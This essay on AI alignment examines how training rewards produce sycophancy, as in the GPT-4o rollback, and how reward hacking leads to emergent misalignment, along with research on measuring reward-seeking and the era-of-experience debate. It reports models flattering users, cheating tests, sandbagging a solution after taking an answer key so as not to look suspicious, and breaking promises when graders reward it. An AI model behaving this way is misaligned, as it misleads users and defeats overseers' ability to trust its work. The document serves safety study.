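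Teaching the model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. The best compromise between persuasion and honesty came from telling the model which tactics were acceptable, training it on a few clean examples, and subtracting points for dishonest tactics. The penalty required a judge that could compare the speech with the list of evidence, a list that El and Zou's audience never had.

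### Hearts and thumbs

Meta has trained a model on the reactions of real users. People who use its chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict which replies would get a heart, and added its predictions to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later.

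In a live trial with at least a million prompts for each version, putting a small weight on hearts in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. The replies became more "positive and bubbly". Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The model that predicted hearts also tended to give refusals lower scores, since few users send a heart after a refusal, even a correct one. Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and under heavy training the model learned to write farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

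OpenAI added a similar signal to ChatGPT in an update to GPT-4o that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. OpenAI later said that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This was a value error judged by what the designers intended, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

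OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how that feedback entered training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines reward signals for several qualities, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

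A weighted average with invented scores shows how this can happen without anyone choosing flattery. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 10 and a flattering one 8, while users rate them 5 and 9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| 40% | 8.0 | 8.4 |

The main signal always scores the honest reply higher, but once users' ratings make up more than a third of the total, training rewards the flattering reply more. OpenAI has not published how much weight it actually gave each signal. It called its account an early assessment and said that changes to the model's memory of earlier conversations may have contributed to the flattery in some cases.

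### The release and the withdrawal

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The results on standard tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The group liked the new model. But this test was unlikely to catch the problem, because if people rate flattery more highly in the training data, which helped to cause the sycophancy, they will also do so in a trial.

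According to OpenAI, some of the staff who spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off, but none had explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss the model's sycophancy. If so, staff had identified the fault by name before the release. In both accounts, the company gave the numbers more weight than its testers' impressions. In the trial, users had also been more likely to come back each day, which managers had come to treat as an important measure of success.

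But ChatGPT's most vocal users complained at once that the model was absurdly flattering. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it answered that the idea had potential. The release had begun on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night the company changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

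The complaints, like the thumbs-up ratings, were feedback from users. But a user who presses thumbs-up is rating one reply, usually about his own idea, whereas the critics were judging how the model treated people in general. OpenAI trained the model on the ratings without anyone asking why users had liked a reply, but staff read the complaints, compared the model's behaviour with what they had intended, and decided that the model was bad despite being popular. The model wasn't trained on that decision, since engineers just restored an older set of parameters.

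OpenAI corrected the problem quickly but incompletely. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it went back to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too sycophantic. The company kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones. Over the following months, their newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. It is unclear from these cases how much flattery contributed, but a thumbs-up button does not record this kind of harm.

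In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and was better at recognizing distress. Some users found the new model cold. OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again, partly because they missed its warmth, and did not withdraw it from ChatGPT until February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had learned to test for sycophancy, but it still had a commercial reason to please users who enjoyed sycophancy.

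### Why people reward flattery

Simulated shoppers approved of false claims that they could not check. Flattery poses a further problem, because the person rating the answer has a personal stake in it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

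They then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict of their own and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half talked to a model that affirmed their actions about as often as commercial systems do, and half talked to one that did not. On a seven-point scale, the people who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

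They also rated the flattering replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Some participants described flattering models as "objective" or "fair". In a separate experiment with invented conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but flattery affected their judgement just as much.

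These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the gap in ratings may reflect dislike of criticism rather than liking for flattery. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. The participants were all in the United States, and they reported what they intended to do about the conflict, not what they later did. Approval versus disapproval is still the relevant comparison for a developer who trains on ratings, because a model that tells users they were wrong will compete with one that tells them they were right.

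The ratings also leave out anyone who wasn't in the conversation. If a man asks whether he was right to keep his sister waiting out of spite, he can reward the model for saying yes, but his sister can't rate the answer. Railton's labourers could at least make trouble for the landowners, whereas a user's friends and relatives may never learn what the chatbot advised.

A slight preference for agreement among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which this happens. In the standard mathematical description of this training, the probability of a reply y to a prompt x changes from π_base(y|x) to

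π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(β·r(x,y)) / Z(x),

where r is the reward, β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Sycophancy increases if replies that agree with a user's false belief are over-represented among the model's high-reward replies.

In the simplest case, all agreeing replies get one reward and all correcting replies another. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time. Under the usual assumption about how preferences reflect rewards, agreement then earns ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than correction. Training multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by 1.5^β, where β is how strongly training favors higher-reward replies. A model that originally agreed with a false belief 20% of the time will agree about 27% of the time if β is 1, 65% if β is 5, and 94% if β is 10, even though raters prefer the correction 40% of the time.

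The same formula would reduce sycophancy if raters preferred replies that correct the user. The effect also depends on how the model behaves before training. If it never agrees with a particular false belief, training has no such replies to reinforce, so accurate beliefs offer some protection. Shapira and colleagues found that the rewards favoured agreement on a substantial share of the prompts they tested. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising. Somebody has to decide which user beliefs are false before applying the penalty, much as Wei and colleagues' judge needed the list of evidence. If an automatic test of correctness rewards wrong answers over right ones, the test is faulty, but a reward learned from ratings may favour wrong answers because it accurately reproduces the raters' preferences.

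### When the model influences its judges

All these calculations treat people's preferences as fixed. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more confident that they were right after one conversation with a model. If they had then rated a model, it would have learned from opinions that a model had helped to form. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this feedback loop could entrench a false belief in a whole population.

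In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone makes a new measurement at each step, so a person who relied only on her own measurements would eventually get it right. But she also tells the AI what she thinks. The AI combines everyone's opinions and reports the result, and she treats its report as independent evidence although it already contains her own view. She becomes more confident, and the AI learns from her greater confidence and reports its next estimate more confidently too.

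Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. The group locks in to a false belief if

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so every unit of confidence that people pass to the AI comes back to them as one unit. If both weights are 0.2, the product is 4, and the returned confidence quadruples on each round trip, while the evidence from new measurements grows only steadily. The group becomes certain of an estimate that depends heavily on its early errors, and later measurements can't shift it. If the product is below 1, the returned confidence fades and everyone reaches the truth.

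Qiu and colleagues point out that people and systems tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so having millions of users may not make the threshold easy to cross. The model also assumes that nobody notices the double counting. In a simulation, 100 copies of a small OpenAI model repeatedly consulted an authority that summarized their views on topics such as population decline, and they converged on opinions near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the copies had instructions to trust the authority and never received new facts.

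Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, the collection of real conversations that Bhatia's team used for fine-tuning. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. It turned downward after each of three dates on which the site switched to a newer version, as one would expect if new versions had learned from earlier users. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a decline, but only two were statistically significant. Something else that changed around the same dates may explain the downturns, and users can write about fewer subjects without changing their views.

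Experiments support each part of the feedback loop between users and models better than they support the whole loop. Ratings from ChatGPT users changed a model, and flattering models changed what people thought of their own conduct. Nobody has yet followed the same people and the same model for long enough to see how much each changes the other.

In the mathematical model, people keep measuring the world for themselves, which pulls their factual beliefs back towards the truth. The model contains no equivalent for values. For a user who wonders whether he treated his sister fairly, the closest thing to a fresh measurement would be to ask her, but the flattering chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' study mentioned the other person's point of view less often. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction would help where users tire of flattery or notice the consequences of bad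 advice. It would help less with a user whom the chatbot had persuaded, since he might still be satisfied a year later, judging by standards he had partly learned from it.

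## Models rewarded for passing tests that they learn to cheat

ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery because they enjoyed it. But developers often score a model's code with automated tests, which run the code on some examples and check the results, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Such tests correct many false beliefs. If a model believes that a programming language numbers list items from one, when it actually numbers them from zero, its code will keep failing until it learns the correct rule.

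But a test checks only what its author thought to check. If a test runs a sorting program on three lists, a model can pass by writing a program that sorts any list, or one that gives the right answer for only those three. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

A model that cheats may have no false beliefs, and may understand the test better than the person who wrote it. If it cheats even though it knows the developers wanted a program that sorts, its values are mistaken by the standard of what they intended, and the test rewards the mistake.

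Leading models still cheat on tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes a model that obtained an answer key without authorization and then deliberately made its own solution worse, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

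### From cheating to other misconduct

Reward hacking would mostly be a nuisance for engineers if it affected only how models behave on tests. The greater worry is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues first reported this in 2025, based on models' answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society.

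*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later findings. Bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports can all have the same effect, which appears in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families. The effect differs from a jailbreak because an affected model may still refuse a direct request for something harmful.

The damage varies from question to question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. So what a model learns from bad examples seems to depend partly on what it had already learned from other text.

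In these experiments, researchers picked the bad examples. Reward hacking is different because a model can find the bad conduct by itself. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), and found that learning to cheat in training also made models misbehave outside it. Højmark and colleagues cite the result as evidence that a cheating model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. (The grader is whatever scores the model, such as a set of tests.)

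That would make the damage hard to repair. Developers normally respond to misconduct by training against it. If a model has learned to aim at the grader's approval, such training may only teach it which conduct the grader dislikes in which situations, without changing that aim. Højmark and colleagues mention an earlier study of theirs that gives this some support. In that study, alignment training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

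### Permission to cheat

The most informative result in this research comes from inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that cheating is acceptable, then remove the instruction afterwards. The scoring and the conduct it rewards stay the same. In an example from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the developers tell the model that they want to find weaknesses in their tests and that "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case."

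MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat misbehaved far less in other ways when the instructions presented cheating as acceptable. Other groups have reported similar benefits. Højmark and colleagues say the protection is partial and cite later work in which models generalized badly despite it.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that whether a model cheats can depend strongly on an instruction. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, practised arithmetic puzzles that they could solve honestly or by tampering with the program that checked the answers. During training, an added sentence drew attention to the loophole, and the models used it nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence, the cheating almost disappeared. The experiment measured only whether the models kept cheating, so it doesn't show whether the rest of their behaviour changed.

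Permission to cheat can change what a model learns from training, even when the reward is the same. Suppose two copies of a model submit the same cheating answer and score one point each, but only one had permission to cheat. The copy without permission could produce the answer only by disregarding what it had learned about the developers' intentions, while the other was following instructions. Training strengthens whatever in the model led to the answer, including disregard for the developers in the first copy and obedience to them in the second. If the copies later work as office assistants, this difference could affect how they treat confidential files, even though neither saw any in training.

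A more mundane explanation is that the models learn to cheat only when the instruction is present. A model might then have the same bad disposition as before, which a similar sentence could trigger. The results of *Countdown-Code* fit this explanation well, and the paper calls the cheating "prompt-conditioned rather than deeply internalized". But the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a change in the model's wider outlook.

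Under either explanation, the points awarded made cheating common during training but did not determine what the model learned. Whether the model became a cheat in general depended on what cheating meant in the situation where the model did it, and the score did not record that.

Changing a model's beliefs in advance may not give the same protection. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that fine-tuning models on synthetic documents, which another model writes to teach particular claims, did not inoculate them against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. Perhaps beliefs learned from documents are too weakly connected to the cheating to change what the model learns from it.

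### One score, several motives

A model's test score can be consistent with several different final values. Suppose, for example, that a coding assistant might have any of three and is competent enough to act on each.

| What the assistant wants | With a sound test | With a flawed test | With no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that works | Working code | Working code | Working code |
| A high score | Working code | A cheat, if that is easier | Anything |
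| To follow instructions | Working code | A cheat only if permitted | Whatever the user asks for |

With a sound test, all three assistants earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them. This is what Yudkowsky's claim that many different goals are stable means in practice. With the flawed test, training favors the assistant that wants a high score over the one that wants working code. If honest work passes 60% of the time and cheating always passes, the first averages 1 point and the second 0.6.

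In *Fitness-Seekers*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that the usual concern about models that want reward on the current task overlooks similar motives that are at least as plausible. For example, an assistant might want to be the version that its developers keep. Like a model that wants reward, it would work hard for a good score, but it would also have a reason to hide its mistakes from people who were not scoring it.

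Many motives can fit the same score, but training may not be equally likely to produce each of them. Zhang and colleagues varied the training schedule to look for models that learned one narrow task as well as before but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples. Such a model could exist, but their training kept producing much the same result. That is a problem when the result is a misaligned model, but it also suggests that the outcome is regular enough to study.

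### Whom does a model try to please?

Researchers can tell the three assistants apart only in situations where the assistants' motives lead to different actions. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, create such situations by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

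*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model may skip hard tests out of habit, without ever thinking about reward. Another may think about reward constantly and still behave very well, because it believes good behaviour scores highest.

The researchers start with two copies of the same model. They fine-tune one on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals in which the grader likes one style of code and users like the opposite style. The other copy gets documents with the preferences swapped. The styles are matters of taste, such as whether to put single or double quotation marks around text. Both copies then do ordinary programming tasks. If f is one of the styles, the measure is

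gap = (rate of f when the grader likes f and users don't) − (rate of f when users like f and the grader doesn't).

For example, rates of 70% and 30% would give a gap of 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model whose only goal was to serve users would have a negative gap.

The grader's preference must conflict with someone else's. A model that learned only that the grader liked double quotation marks might reasonably infer that users liked them too, and switch to them for the users' sake. The preference is also better taught through documents than stated in the prompt, where a suspicious model may recognize a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

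The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They also applied it to a reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less, but its trainers already thought it had absorbed the cheating less thoroughly.

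They then tested copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during a long run of reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law. So reinforcement learning had increased the grader's influence on the model without making the model easier to influence in general.

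Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without it. Some copies had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. These are the rates at which they broke the promise:

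| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late model believed that honesty would score well, it kept its promise more often than the early model did, so it was not simply less honest. Its honesty had become almost entirely instrumental, like that of the shop's sales agent, and a change of belief could switch it on or off. The method cannot show whether the late model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

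There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. In the early model, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its previous rate, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest regardless of who the documents said wanted it. The main comparison also follows a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 by comparing published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, but Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, for reward-seeking to develop. Until someone finds out which, it would be rash to assume that every model trained against automatic tests turns out like the late version of o3.

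### Traits that spread without being rewarded

A general account of which motives training favours would help to explain the difference between o3 and Olmo. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, provide one piece of it. They ask how the average level of any trait, T, changes in one step of training. Let s be a score for how much of the trait an answer shows, and let ω be the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. Then

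ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance on the right is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to become likelier, and negative when they tend to become rarer. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a population. (A further term covers cases in which the trait score of a given answer changes during training, as it can when researchers measure something inside the model.)

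Suppose that a fifth of a model's answers ignore something the user asked for, and that these answers pass the tests more often than the rest. If a training step makes them 1.5 times as likely, their share rises from 20% to 30%, and the covariance is 0.1. The tests didn't measure whether the model followed the user's request. The trait spread because it happened to be correlated with passing, and a trait correlated with failing would have declined in the same way. A trait that appeared in none of the model's answers could not have spread.

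This explains more exactly why permission to cheat might work. If cheating is forbidden, every cheating answer is also disobedient, so rewarding them increases disobedience. Allowing cheating removes the covariance between reward and disobedience, even though cheating answers earn just as much reward.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After 100 training steps, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely matched the change the researchers measured.

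They call this behaviour sycophancy, but it could also come from a mistaken belief about how reliable the hints are. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as a random guess, so a model that is weak at arithmetic does well to follow it. The model goes wrong later because it keeps following hints after they have stopped being reliable. More training with bad hints would presumably correct that, whereas a model whose goal was to agree with people might keep agreeing wherever doing so did not lower its reward.

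Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same problem on a larger scale. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to identify which pressure produces a bad trait, so that developers can remove the cause instead of penalizing the symptoms.

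Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as reinforcement learning continues, because tracking the grader's preferences is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. Spreading the same amount of computing power over more kinds of task could add to the effect. Suppose developers have enough computing power for 1,000 training steps. If they use them all on one kind of task, a habit that is useful only for that task gets 1,000 steps of practice. If they divide them evenly among 100 kinds of task, each such habit gets ten. But the habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task, so it still gets up to 1,000 steps.

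The conclusion depends on conditions that may not hold. Working out what the grader rewards has to carry over between tasks and score higher than the alternatives, and the model has to do it at least occasionally before training can reinforce it. Careful reasoning and trying to understand what the user needs also carry over. Reward-seeking gains its advantage over an equally general good motive from flaws in the tests, not from the variety of tasks alone, because a model that attends to the test scores higher wherever the test doesn't match the user's needs.

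This also affects the proposal to widen the range of situations in training. Adding a clearance sale exposed the shop's dishonest agent because the owner penalized deception that profit would have rewarded. Adding a hundred more kinds of coding task, each with its own automatic tests, would not expose a cheating model in the same way, because a model that can work out what its graders check will pass all the tests.

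### Would better tests be enough?

Many engineers would say simply that the models did what faulty tests rewarded, and that the remedy is to write better tests. This view has considerable merit, because a model can't learn disobedience from successful cheating if cheating never succeeds, and each loophole developers close removes some of the reward for bad conduct. The work on inoculation gives no reason to think that a model trained on sound tests would have turned against its developers.

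But companies with strong reasons to write sound tests have not managed to do so, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol indicate. Developers also have to close loopholes before a model finds them, and more capable models find more. This difficulty may be temporary, since developers can also use capable models to look for loopholes.

Training can make a model behave badly in other situations even when the test has no loophole. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The model learned to betray its cooperative opponent, and afterwards it was consistently more selfish in other tests, including one in which a player decides how much money to share. The score was accurate and the model did not cheat. The researchers did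 reward selfishness, as a defender of better tests could point out, but only in a game, and a person might play a game ruthlessly and still treat people fairly outside it.

Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic test also scored answers correctly, giving a point for the right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The problem was in the prompts, whose hints were right too often. So "better tests" has to mean training situations with no misleading patterns of any kind, and creating those is much more work than checking code more thoroughly.

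Even a perfect grader would give all three coding assistants the same score. Better tests would reduce the pressure towards bad motives, but they can't show which motive a model has acquired. To find that out, developers need something like the experiment with two sets of documents, in which researchers change the model's beliefs and observe what else changes.

Redwood Research has proposed planning for tests that stay flawed. *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests that developers choose in advance which motivation a model is most likely to learn from cheating, and make it a harmless form of reward-seeking. This motivation would work like a dam's spillway, which takes the water the dam can't hold. That might well be safer than leaving the outcome to chance. But the model would still want a score when its developers wanted it to care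 about the work, and they would have to make sure it stayed harmless when no score was available.

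## The proposal to let agents learn from rewards measured in the world

All the language models discussed so far first learned from human writing, and rewards then adjusted what they had learned. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton propose making rewards the main source of learning. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They predict that agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions, and they sketch a way for users to correct an agent's aims while it learns.

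### The limits of human text

Human text can teach a model only what people have already found out. Silver and Sutton argued in 2025 that developers had used up most of the text good enough to improve a strong model, or soon would. As an example of learning from experience instead, they cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using software to check them.

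Training an agent to imitate people also preserves their mistakes. Silver and Sutton imagine that an agent trained on human thought five thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained a thousand years ago in terms of God. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles. An agent that cannot do the same will remain "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

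This is a good argument about beliefs but harder to extend to values. A model trained on British writing from 1750 would have absorbed the physics of the time and the view that slavery was normal. Experiments would in time have exposed the errors in the physics, but none of the experiments that Silver and Sutton describe would have exposed the error about slavery. Correcting values therefore depends on the design of the reward.

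### Two nested optimizations

Silver and Sutton think the world contains many quantities that could serve as rewards, and that maximizing even one of them might require a wide range of skills. But an agent devoted to a single quantity would not do whatever its user asked. They therefore suggest letting the user's goal determine which measurements count toward the reward. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and output the reward. The user would report how satisfied she was, and her answers would be used to adjust the network.

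They call this a bi-level optimization and describe it only in words. In symbols, let m be the measurements at each moment, w the adjustable numbers in the network, and r_w(m) the resulting reward. The lower level finds the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions:

π_w = the policy π that maximizes the expected total of r_w(m).

The upper level chooses w by its effect on F, the user's satisfaction:

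w* = the w that maximizes the expected value of F when the agent follows π_w.

The agent can try many actions between reports from the user, which is why Silver and Sutton say a small amount of human data could support a large amount of learning.

In their fitness example, a user asks the agent to "improve my fitness", and the reward depends on her heart rate, sleep and steps. Suppose the reward is

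r = a·(steps in thousands) + b·(hours of sleep) − c·(resting heart rate),

with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.1 to begin with, and the agent has found two plans.

| Plan | Steps per day | Sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward if b = 1 | Reward if b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks late at night | 14,000 | 5.5 hours | 65 | 13.0 | 24.0 |
| Shorter walks in the morning | 10,000 | 7.5 hours | 62 | 11.3 | 26.3 |

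At the lower level, the agent chooses the late walks, which earn 13.0 against 11.3 for the morning walks. After two weeks the user is exhausted and rates her satisfaction at 3 out of 10. The upper level tries other weights and raises b to 3. The morning walks now earn more, so the agent switches to them, and the user's rating rises to 8. Any value of b above 1.85 would have had the same effect.

The low weight on sleep was a value error, judged by the user's satisfaction. Her rating corrected it, which her sleep tracker could not have done alone. The scheme is consistent with Yudkowsky's point 21 because it relies on a person to judge which results matter.

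She judges the plan after living with it, so she knows more than an expert who approves it before it is tried. But she can still be satisfied with something bad for her, as ChatGPT's users were with flattery.

### What Silver and Sutton expect for safety

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their approach will increase some risks. An agent that works alone for months gives people fewer chances to intervene, and an agent that stops thinking in human terms may be harder to understand.

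They also expect benefits, because an agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change. In a pandemic, for example, a fixed program might go on recommending a crowded gym, while a learning agent could detect that circumstances had changed. It could also detect that its own behaviour was distressing people, and stop.

The reward can change too. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips consumes all the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton reply that signs of human concern could alter the reward long before that happened, much as people revise a target when they see others gaming it. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

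Finally, experiments in the physical world take time, including trials of drugs designed by AI, and such delays may slow any attempt by AI to improve itself. This seems right for medicine, but these delays would not slow learning that needs only a computer. AlphaProof, for example, produced its hundred million proofs without laboratory experiments.

The claim about distress is persuasive only if the reward is already right. An agent needs an accurate belief to notice that a user is upset, but it also needs a reason to stop upsetting her, and in this scheme that reason comes from her effect on the reward. Silver said on a DeepMind podcast that he did not claim to have the answers and that much research remained.

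### Learning what people want without wanting it

Steven Byrnes, who devised the story of Ev, replied in April 2025 with *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that the most powerful future AI will probably be a reinforcement learning agent. But he expects the proposed scheme to produce agents that do not care whether people live or die, and that cooperate only while it benefits them.

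He begins with what an agent can learn by watching people. Suppose it sees a man called Ahmed queue and come away with ice cream. It learns that Ahmed wanted ice cream and that queuing is a way to get it. This gives the agent a reason to join the queue only if it already wants ice cream. This is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" as a learning problem, and it applies equally to facts about other minds, since a hunter can understand what a deer wants and use that knowledge to kill it.

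Most people react to Ahmed differently. They want to fit in, especially with people they admire, so seeing what others do also affects what they want to do. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which he regards as part of the brain's own reward function. An agent without such drives would resemble a human sociopath. If cooperation paid off in 95% of situations, it would learn to cooperate in those and not in the other 5%. Byrnes cites psychologists who tried to teach empathy to psychopaths but apparently made them better at faking it.

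Pretraining turns a language model's observations directly into behaviour. When the next letter in a training text is "a", training makes the model more likely to write "a" in the same context. The model doesn't first need a goal of writing like a person. But people imitate selectively. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up than if someone you despise does.

Byrnes therefore takes a language model's kindness as some evidence that the kindness is genuine, since the model has copied the habits of people who are mostly kind. He warns that this may become less true as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. The later experiment on OpenAI's o3 fits his warning. Near the end of its training, o3 kept or broke promises largely according to what it believed the grader rewarded.

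### Forty thousand steps on a paint shaker

Byrnes also doubts that any combination of measurements would be safe to maximize. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach her tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for her sleep could drug her, and one rewarded for her progress in Spanish could bribe the examiner or steal money to pay for tutors. These are cases of reward hacking by an agent that acts in the world instead of writing code.

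The fitness example shows why adjusting the weights may not help. Suppose the paint shaker records 40,000 steps a day while the user sleeps 7.5 hours and her resting heart rate rises to 70 from lack of exercise. With b = 3, this plan scores 55.5, more than twice as much as the morning walks. The upper level could cut the weight on steps or raise the weight on heart rate, but the walks would score higher only if a thousand steps counted for no more than about a quarter as much as one heartbeat per minute. Steps would then matter very little compared with her heart rate, which the agent could lower with a drug instead of a walk.

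Byrnes makes the same point about a reward with a hundred adjustable weights. If every setting leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, he writes, the system is "a 100-dimensional snake pit", and choosing cleverly among the settings does not help. Silver and Sutton could answer that their reward comes from a neural network, which might learn that 40,000 steps and a rising heart rate do not go together. But the agent could then slow the shaker down. Byrnes expects that after each improvement the agent will still game the reward, but in a different way. He supports this with examples and a challenge to propose a reward that he cannot exploit. These are good evidence that the problem is hard, but they do not prove that every possible network would fail.

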